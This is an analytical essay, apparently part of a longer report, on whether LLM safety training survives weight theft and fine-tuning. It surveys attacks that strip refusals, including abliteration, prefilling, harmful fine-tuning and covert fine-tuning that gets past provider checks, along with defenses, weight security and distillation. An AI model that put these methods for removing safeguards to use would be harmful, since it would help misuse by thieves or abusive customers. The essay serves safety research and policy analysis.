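TAR and most of its successors try to keep fine-tuning from working. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two attacks that don't use fine-tuning, prefilling and abliteration. Abliteration edits the weights to delete an internal signal that the model relies on to refuse. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defense meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm.

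The attacks raised success rates from mostly under 10% to 16–97%, depending on the model and the test. Abliteration caused most of the increase. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model protected by SEAM, it raised success from 0–2% to 73–96% on three sets of harmful requests. The rise was smaller for the same model protected by TAR, from 5% to 26% on one of those sets. Prefilling alone added only a few percentage points for SEAM on that set, and not many more on the others.

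These figures somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of abliteration on the larger model and counted a request as answered if any version succeeded. With a single version chosen in advance, success on the same set was 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. The conclusion hardly changes for SEAM. TAR did resist a single attempt, but it had also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%.

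Kuo and colleagues also built a partial fix that simulates abliteration during safety training. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% on the undefended model to 67%, and that of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0%. They argue that the models remain vulnerable because they still contain the harmful knowledge, and that a defense that only suppresses it leaves an attacker many ways to bring it out. A shorter account of the finding, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, says current defenses "have not moved beyond shallow alignment", a weakness researchers first described in ordinary safety training.

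Starting safety training earlier doesn't obviously solve this. In safety pretraining, developers train in good behavior during pretraining instead of adding it at the end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested one such model, SafeLM-1.7B, along with a Llama model that had a self-destructive safeguard. Combining prefilling with a malicious system prompt still greatly increased harmful answers, as did deleting the refusal signal. SafeLM is very small, so the result doesn't rule out safety pretraining in general.

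### Why the defenses wear off

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures share a common cause, rather than being separate mistakes that could each be fixed on their own. It examines fifteen defenses and finds two basic strategies. Some defenses try to prevent the model from learning harmful behavior, while others let it learn but try to ruin its general abilities in the process.

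To pursue either strategy, the defender has to represent the future attacker somehow during training. Zloczower and colleagues found four ways of doing this:

- Some methods keep the model safe when its weights or internal activity shift by a limited amount.
- Some remove useful information from the model's internal response to harmful requests.
- Some, like TAR, simulate a short attack.
- Some tie harmful learning to a loss of ability, so that progress on one damages the other.

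Each of these defenses protects only against attackers who stay within certain limits. The defender has to set those limits before releasing the weights, after which an attacker can decide how long to train. Once training moves the weights outside the region the defense covers, nothing maintains the protection.

If this is right, resistance should fade when the attacker only trains for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models at three learning rates (72 runs). In each run, they fine-tuned the defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps) and measured harmfulness and ability along the way.

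All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. After three passes through the data, the defenses made almost no difference for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Results for the other models were less uniform. A defense called VAA kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model began with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defense. On Qwen3 with the same defense, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which an attacker might regard as a failure. In other cases, the attack seems to have made the model both more harmful and more capable. Llama-2 protected by a defense called Vaccine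 went from 0.013 to 0.393 on harmfulness, and its ability score also rose.

The experiment used one dataset and a single run for each combination, so the individual numbers are not very reliable. It also can't show that every defense must wear off. VAA on Zephyr might have lasted longer, or it might have failed a thousand steps later. But 72 out of 72 is strong evidence that the six methods mostly delay the removal of safety training.

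### Leaving the knowledge out

If the problem is that harmful knowledge remains in the model, the natural alternative is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter works in up to two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they are kept. In the second stage, a small AI classifier checks the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers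 saw no loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind they had removed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They say this beats earlier methods, which add safeguards after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

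This is the expected advantage of filtering, since the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

Filtering does little, though, when the prompt supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the ordinary ones. A model that can search the web might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage too, so the model may not be adding much. That reply is weaker when the hard part is combining information from many papers, which is what people use these models for.

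Circuit breaking impaired the model's use of dangerous biology information supplied in the prompt. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defense tested, including the two together.

For a closed model, the weakness could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous biology information in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. The model itself would then contain little of this information for other users to extract. This resembles the Redwood Research plan to keep virology out of the main model, but it would not require a second model.

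O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false information about biological threats, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous questions instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the fake documents familiarized the models with biology in a way that helped them guess, and that the falsehoods didn't fit together well enough for a model to absorb them.

It is unclear how far the main result applies to frontier models. The models tested were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a test of mostly harmless weapons-related knowledge. A stronger model might infer more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data. The attack was also cheap, taking 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The same attack on a model 100 times larger would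 cost very roughly $10,000. The attack used less than 0.06% as much text as pretraining, so an attacker could use far more before training a new model made more sense.

Filtering also suits only narrow fields such as virology. It doesn't suit hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, or bad habits such as dishonesty.

### Simulating longer attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) returned to TAR's idea of simulating attacks during training. Its method, PATCHER, targets the mismatch between the short simulated attacks and the long ones that real attackers can run.

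Simulating long attacks is expensive if the defender needs a new one for every adjustment. PATCHER therefore runs one 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and reuses it for the next 1,000 adjustments. The defense training minimizes

$$\alpha \, \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \, \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives safe answers. The first term makes the model safe after the attack and the second makes it safe before, and $\alpha$ was one half in the main experiments. Fifteen rounds of this take 4,500 simulated attack steps. A fresh attack for each of the 15,000 adjustments would take 4.5 million.

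The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest math problems. When the method replaced ordinary safety training, the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests fell from 56.0% to 18.2%, from 38.8% to 18.1% and from 58.6% to 26.5%. Training with the method took 1.5 to 2.25 times as long.

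PATCHER worked less well when the attacker's data differed from the data used in the rehearsals. With one unfamiliar dataset, it reduced the attack's success rate on the first set of requests only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The defense also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Zloczower and colleagues would predict both limits, and their own attack, which uses 9,000 examples that are all harmful, is much harsher than PATCHER's main test.

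PATCHER comes with a mathematical argument for why longer rehearsals should help. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the direction in which the defender adjusts the weights, caused by rehearsing $T_{\text{train}}$ steps when the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$. For a small enough learning rate $\eta$, and ignoring terms of order $\eta^2$,

$$\sigma \leq \eta \, \big( M_{-} T_{\text{test}} + M_{+} G \, (T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) \big)$$

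where $M_{-}$, $M_{+}$ and $G$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Longer rehearsals shrink the second term. For a 2,000-step attack, though, going from 50 to 300 rehearsed steps shrinks it only from 1,950 to 1,700 times its constants, so the whole bound tightens by at most 13%. In the experiments, the defense was poor at 50 steps and much better at 300, so the bound explains little of the improvement. The first term is more telling. It grows with the length of the attack even if the rehearsal is just as long, so the guarantee weakens against an attacker who keeps going. That doesn't prove the defense fails, since this is only an upper limit on the error.

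PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts alone, which may matter more for closed models than the main result. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 53.5% to 15.0%, and that of another fell from 95.5% to 53.5%. If this holds for large models, work on resistance to removal would also produce some breadth, and the two programs would be less separate than their definitions suggest. The evidence is still limited to one experiment on a small model.

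### What a fair test needs

Four teams have measured how well TAR preserves refusals under fine-tuning, and their results range from a clear benefit to a large harm, depending on the test. The teams used different measures, so results can be meaningfully compared only within each row.

| Tested by | Model | What the score measures | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Jailbreak success after tampering | 72.5% | 63.9% |
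| Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Average harmfulness, 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack success on one set of requests | 56.0% | 91.2% |

The last row comes from the developers of a rival method, who had no special reason to get the best results from TAR. Still, a defense making a model so much easier to corrupt is odd, and it suggests that the details of how a team applies a defense can matter as much as which defense it uses.

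Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state that a model's safeguards survive a given number of steps of further training, on a given amount of data, by someone with a given level of skill.

Testers should then try hard to disprove that statement. They should repeat each attack with different random orderings and settings and report the worst result, because an attacker can try many times and keep the best attempt. They should attack an undefended model the same way for comparison, and continue past the claimed limit to see whether protection fades gradually or collapses. They should also include attacks without fine-tuning and combinations of attacks, which is how O'Brien and colleagues found the gap in their own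 defense.

Measuring ability alongside harm is just as important, because a defense or an attack can look very successful even when it has badly damaged the model's abilities. In one of Hossain and colleagues' runs without the limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18% while the model appeared very harmful.

Flawed test questions can also make a model seem to have recovered dangerous knowledge when it has only learned to guess better. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They removed the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

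### Is the work futile, or just young?

Given this record, it may be impossible to make safety training hard to remove, because the defender moves first and the attacker can see the result, take as long as necessary and try again after every failure. Or these may be the normal early failures of a field that has had only a few years and modest resources.

Among defenses that protect refusals, newer ones did not do better than older ones in the same test, although they should have if the field is merely young. In Hossain and colleagues' own comparison, on the one model where TAR helped, it lowered average harmfulness by more than SDD, a method from 2025. Neglect isn't a full explanation either, since twelve of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues examined date from 2025 or later. Larger models also don't seem to resist fine-tuning better. In a small additional test by Hossain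 and colleagues, Llama-3-70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Filtering, on the other hand, substantially increased the effort an attack requires, which suggests that the work is not futile. It used a new strategy, after years of refining the old one had achieved little. PATCHER's results and the tuned version of Booster also suggest that some resistance to weak attacks is achievable.

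The claim that the field is underfunded is harder to check. Nearly all of this work used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and PATCHER's training runs lasted a few hours, a tiny effort compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a leading model. These experiments therefore don't show what a large effort would achieve. But low spending doesn't show that higher spending would help, and Zloczower and colleagues' explanation, that the attacker chooses the training budget last, doesn't depend on how much is spent on research.

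Training a model to refuse to use knowledge it still has looks close to hopeless with current ideas if an attacker can fine-tune the model for as long as they like. It does look achievable to make a model ignorant of a narrow field, so that restoring the knowledge takes real work, though the published demonstration uses small models and covers only biology. This assessment would change if a refusal-based defense survived a year of attacks by outside researchers, or if someone found an attack that restores a filtered model's knowledge with little effort.

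How quickly a developer can apply each method affects the claim that depth research can wait until it's needed. If something like PATCHER worked well enough, a company could apply it to a finished model in a short time. Filtering has the best results so far, but a developer can't add it in an emergency because it has to happen before pretraining, which takes weeks or months. It also can't protect a model whose weights are already outside the developer's control.

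## How secure are frontier weights, and what would depth add after a theft?

A developer has to decide how much to spend on deep safety training before it knows whether its weights will be stolen. That decision depends on which attackers could steal the weights and whether safety training would hinder those attackers.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skills, and defined a matching security level for each.

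| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what each level requires. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. With the experts' help, it then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

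The estimates for the strongest attackers are the least certain, because the experts agreed much less about those attackers than about weaker ones. Each estimate also covers only one operation. A state with a 10% chance of success per operation would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, puts the leading developers at roughly level 3 overall, though some of their measures belong to level 4. For example, Anthropic lets only approved software run on employees' devices. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, but level 4 requires these limits to be built into the hardware, and Anthropic's are in the network.

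Anthropic's own account is broadly consistent with level 3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aims to protect its stronger models' weights against most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-like resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, according to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic promises less than level 3 on this point.

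Anthropic published a second risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, the company says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the attackers it excludes. It also expects stopping them to get harder, because its models run in a growing number of data centers, some more secure than others, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defenses.

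Anthropic's plans suggest that a large improvement in security is at least several months away. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that it could isolate its systems from outside networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The roadmap also says that AI might be able to do the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing could arrive before the July deadline.

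Less is publicly known about other developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra security for any model that reaches or is likely to reach its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases it. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds little explanation of what that security would involve, and makes a similar criticism of the industry as a whole. The level 3 estimate is therefore based mainly on Anthropic's disclosures and outsiders' judgment.

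On this evidence, it's reasonable to assume that only the developer can change a closed model's weights when the attackers are ordinary criminals, but that assumption is much weaker when a leading state makes theft a priority.

### What has gone wrong so far

RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. The first version of Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, and Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to some outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well today's closed developers would withstand a break-in.

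As of December 2025, no theft of model weights from a closed developer had been publicly confirmed. This is some evidence against theft by criminals, who might try to sell a model or demand a ransom for it, but a state would have good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most capable state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

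Unauthorized use of a model is a different kind of failure, and there is a confirmed case. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. According to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, the group reportedly used a contractor's login details and guessed web addresses to get in, then used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites.

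Anthropic's August report gives a somewhat different account of what appears to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the access and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

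The intruders could send Mythos Preview requests but couldn't retrain it, so making its safety training harder to remove would have made no difference. The breadth of that training mattered more than usual, because the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were not running on that route. They had been off for all the contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms since May 2025. Over eleven months, roughly 50,000 people had exchanged about 133 million messages with models, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped them from recording suspicious traffic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic had relied on the models' own refusals for protection much more than it intended.

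### Is it possible to keep weights from a determined state?

Brundage argues for optimism in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but first gives the pessimistic case. Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. States can also spend enormous sums on attacks. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. AI companies depend on software and hardware from many suppliers, and some of their employees might be spies or under pressure from one. Strict security also slows research. A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals won't accept a measure that halves its speed, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers it relies on.

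Brundage replies that weights are unusually well suited to protection, because they are very large and almost nobody needs to copy them. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model requests, or sometimes to fine-tune it. A company can provide this through a channel too slow to carry the weights out. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could leave the data center without explanation, copying them all would take 200 days, which gives the company time to notice.

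This would not protect everything. Brundage expects that most research ideas will be too costly to keep secret, since an employee can carry them out in memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. But a thief who has the ideas still has to pay for training. Brundage wants stealing the weights to be more expensive than training a comparable model, and only for the few models that justify the effort.

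Brundage argues that strong security can coexist with heavy use, citing the private keys that underlie online encryption, which companies routinely protect while billions of people depend on them. The comparison is limited because a key is tiny and can stay inside one specialized device, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of chips in many places. The service also sends out a great deal of text, and a thief who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in it. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, which might help catch this.

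Brundage makes a good case that the problem is solvable, but developers need a solution soon. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, cites RAND as saying that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. A national program to reach level 5 is still only a proposal, by RAND researcher Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. For the next year or so, it seems safer to assume that a leading state could steal a frontier model if it tried hard enough.

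### How capability leaves without the weights

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since 2024, and CyberScoop quotes the agencies' view that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* notes.

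People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) describes its influence as "plausibly significant", alongside smuggled chips, espionage and other help from US sources. Brundage thought that people sometimes overstated it, because DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models even if it had learned from one of them. But R1 was an early case, and later accusations involve much more data.

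Anthropic tested this effect directly by fine-tuning base models on records of its own models' conversations, with and without defenses against distillation. The defenses paraphrase and shorten some of the text a model writes while working through a task, which makes it less useful to learn from. They clearly reduced the base models' gains in coding and cyberattack skills, though results for biology were mixed. The reduction implies that unprotected conversations transfer useful ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats roughly 10,000 conversations as enough for a successful attack and describes the company's defenses as "not yet highly robust".

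A distilled model doesn't necessarily inherit the original's safety training. Suppose a company collects 10,000 answers, including 200 refusals. It can delete the refusals and train its own base model on the rest. That model will learn to write code without learning when to decline. RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that distilled models can lose built-in safeguards.

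Making the original model's safety training harder to remove wouldn't help against distillation, because the distilling company never has the original's weights. Broader safety training might help a little, because a rival can't collect explanations of how to make a nerve agent from a model that reliably refuses to give them or never learned the subject. But general skills such as programming, which are also useful for hacking, would still transfer.

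A rival that can easily distill a model has less reason to steal its weights. As developers block distillation and check their customers more carefully, theft becomes more attractive by comparison, which Anthropic gives as another reason to expect more attempts.

### What depth would add after a theft

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computers and a description of the model's structure, which RAND says the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Safety training is then the developer's only remaining protection, and its value depends on how the resources needed to remove it compare with those the thief has.

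Removing a model's safeguards is cheap at present. It costs very roughly $10,000 for a large model with filtered training data, and probably less for one that relies on ordinary refusals. The table compares that cost, and one a hundred times higher, with three budgets. The state's budget is the low end of RAND's range for North Korea's yearly spending on cyber operations, and the other two are assumptions.

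| Who has the weights | Budget | Share of budget if removal costs $10,000 | Share if it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | $400 million | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| A criminal group | $1 million | 1% | 100% |
| Someone who downloads a later leak | $5,000 | 200% | 20,000% |

A hundredfold increase in resistance could stop the criminal group but would hardly inconvenience the state. It would matter even less to larger states, given that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A state may also want the model mainly for programming and research, which safety training doesn't prevent.

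Deep safety training can add little to good security. Level 3 security should already stop most of the attackers who lack the resources to undo the training. The attackers it doesn't stop are mostly states, which could undo it easily.

A thief might also take a helpful-only model or the base model from before safety training, and deep safety training in the released version would then give no protection. Filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data would still help, because it affects the base model and every version made from it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security for internal models that are more dangerous than the public ones. This would probably be a cheaper remedy than deeper training.

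Depth matters more if the weights spread. A state would normally keep a stolen model to itself, but states lose secrets too. RAND's examples of serious breaches include some at US intelligence agencies, and WikiLeaks said in 2017 that it had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. An insider with nothing like a state's budget could also post a model online. Both leaks that RAND mentions ended with the weights on the public internet, where people with very little money could get them.

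The cost of running the model is also a barrier for these people. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $1,800 a day, so six days of use would cost more than the $10,000 needed to strip the model's safeguards. Raising the cost of stripping them to $1 million would make a difference to these people, but the small increases that most current defenses offer would not.

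Even if depth made safety training much harder to remove, the protection might not last, because anyone who removed the training could post the altered weights for everybody else. If 10 groups have the money and skill to remove the training, and each has a 1% chance of sharing the result, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 100 such groups, it is 63%. Depth would therefore delay misuse by people who get the weights from others more reliably than it would prevent it.

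The earlier calculation of the value of depth research used 1% as the share of harm from stolen weights that added depth would avert. That is plausible if states remain the main concern. Suppose a state that keeps the model causes 90% of the expected harm and later recipients cause the rest, and that depth averts 0.1% of the harm from the state and 10% of the harm from later recipients. Depth then averts about 1.1% of the total. If public leaks accounted for half of the harm, it would avert about 5%, and the value of depth against theft would rise from 0.15 to about 0.76 in the units of that calculation. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the case for resistance depends much more on how likely a stolen model is to become public than on how likely a state is to steal it.

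The delay also matters less if comparable models soon become available to everyone. If an equally capable open-weight model appears ten months after a leak, a defense that lasts one month covers only a tenth of the time when people could get those capabilities only from the leaked model.

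## Does controlling fine-tuning access keep safety training intact?

A company that sells fine-tuning access keeps its weights secret but lets outsiders change them. So the premise that only the developer can change a closed model depends on which models customers can train and how well the developer's checks catch training that damages a model's behavior.

### What a customer can do

The large providers run the service in much the same way:

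1. The customer writes examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer, and uploads them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, asks for at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
2. The provider screens the examples. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a fixed severity level, the job fails and a message names the categories, as Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains.
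3. The provider trains the model. The customer can set the number of passes through the data and scale the size of each update. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, training takes minutes to hours and adjusts only a small set of weights.
4. The provider tests the tuned model. OpenAI checks 13 categories of harmful output and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.
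5. The customer sends requests to the tuned model while the provider monitors them. OpenAI has said that it also keeps running automated safety tests on tuned models.

Microsoft's customers can't change the test thresholds. They can, however, take a tuned model and tune it again.

These checks look better suited to catching offensive content than to preventing a catastrophe. Microsoft's four categories include nothing about weapons or hacking, although its description dates from the GPT-4o era and the company may test for more now. OpenAI has a category for help with illegal acts, which presumably covers both, but the example it gives is shoplifting. Neither list includes deceiving the user or working around a restriction.

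When OpenAI and Microsoft reject a fine-tuning job, they tell the customer which categories failed. OpenAI also suggests how to pass next time, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. That's fair to an honest customer with a messy dataset, but it also lets an attacker test whether a disguised harmful dataset will pass. Greenblatt's plan for tolerating jailbreaks depends on failed attempts being risky for the attacker. Here they may carry no risk unless the provider treats repeated failures as suspicious.

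Screening is harder still in reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies requests and a way to score answers instead of the answers. Google offers this for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Customers can score answers with their own code, and a few dozen requests can be enough for training. Filtering only the requests doesn't reveal which answers the scoring favors, so the provider must also inspect the scoring code or rely on testing the finished model.

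### Who sells access in late 2026

Fine-tuning access to the strongest models has narrowed over the past year. In November 2025 Google let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic already restricted tuning to older or smaller models.

| Developer | Leading model, November 2025 | Most capable models open to tuning then | Open to tuning in December 2026 |
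|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash and smaller models, apparently no Gemini 4 model |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 models, for active existing customers only |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Apparently none |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It shut out new organizations on May 7, 2026, and in July it shut out existing ones that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and every model customers have tuned from it. The announcement covers only self-serve tuning, so OpenAI may still tune models under private contracts.

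In May 2026, by contrast, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, one of OpenAI's stronger models, from a private trial to what it calls "gated" general availability. This resembles Greenblatt's suggestion to allow fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts, though GPT-5 was nine months old by then.

Google withdrew tuning and then brought it back. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production complained that Google was about to shut the model down and that no Gemini 3 model could replace it. Google opened tuning for three smaller Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In the same two months, Google launched four Gemini 4 models but didn't announce tuning for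 any of them.

Anthropic's models were never widely tunable. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon's cloud business had the only managed service for tuning Claude, and the service covered Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's most compact model. Amazon stopped accepting new tuning jobs for that model in most regions in March 2026 and scheduled the last regional shutdown for November 27, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The software vendor CallSphere says that no later Claude model can be tuned. CallSphere is a weak source, since it also says that tuning Claude 3 Haiku can't override priorities from Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which appeared almost two years after the model. But no announcement from Amazon or Anthropic suggests that a newer Claude model can be tuned.

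None of the three developers appears to let ordinary customers fine-tune its best model, which makes premise 2 somewhat stronger than it was a year ago. But the models customers can fine-tune are still capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in software. A customer who removed the model's refusals might gain a useful hacking assistant.

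Google also meets some of the demand for fine-tuning without letting anyone retrain a model. It offers versions of several Gemini 4 models that are more permissive about cybersecurity, but only to customers it has approved for defensive work. A security company that wants fewer refusals can apply for one, but these versions don't help a company that wants a model to learn its own filing system.

### How attackers get past the checks

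Early fine-tuning services let through very crude attacks. In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, could make it follow almost any harmful instruction. Screening should catch this attack now, because the examples were openly harmful.

Controls on fine-tuning access can miss a well-disguised attack. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which every example looked harmless by itself. Training on it taught GPT-4 to recognize disguised harmful requests and answer them in the same disguise. The tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Data inspection, safety tests of the model, and filters on its inputs and outputs all failed to detect the attack.

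This result is the most damaging for anyone relying on access controls, because a single technique defeated the checks before training, after training and during use. Adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent. But if all three screen text for harmful meaning, a disguise that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 10%.

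*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) extends the point to any defense that judges examples or answers one at a time. An attacker can spread the harmful content over many items, none of which is suspicious alone. The paper also says its attack isn't the most practical one available and doesn't raise short-term risk. Its argument doesn't rule out checks on the dataset as a whole or on the tuned model's internal activity. The developer has access to both, which it wouldn't if someone tuned an open-weight model at home.

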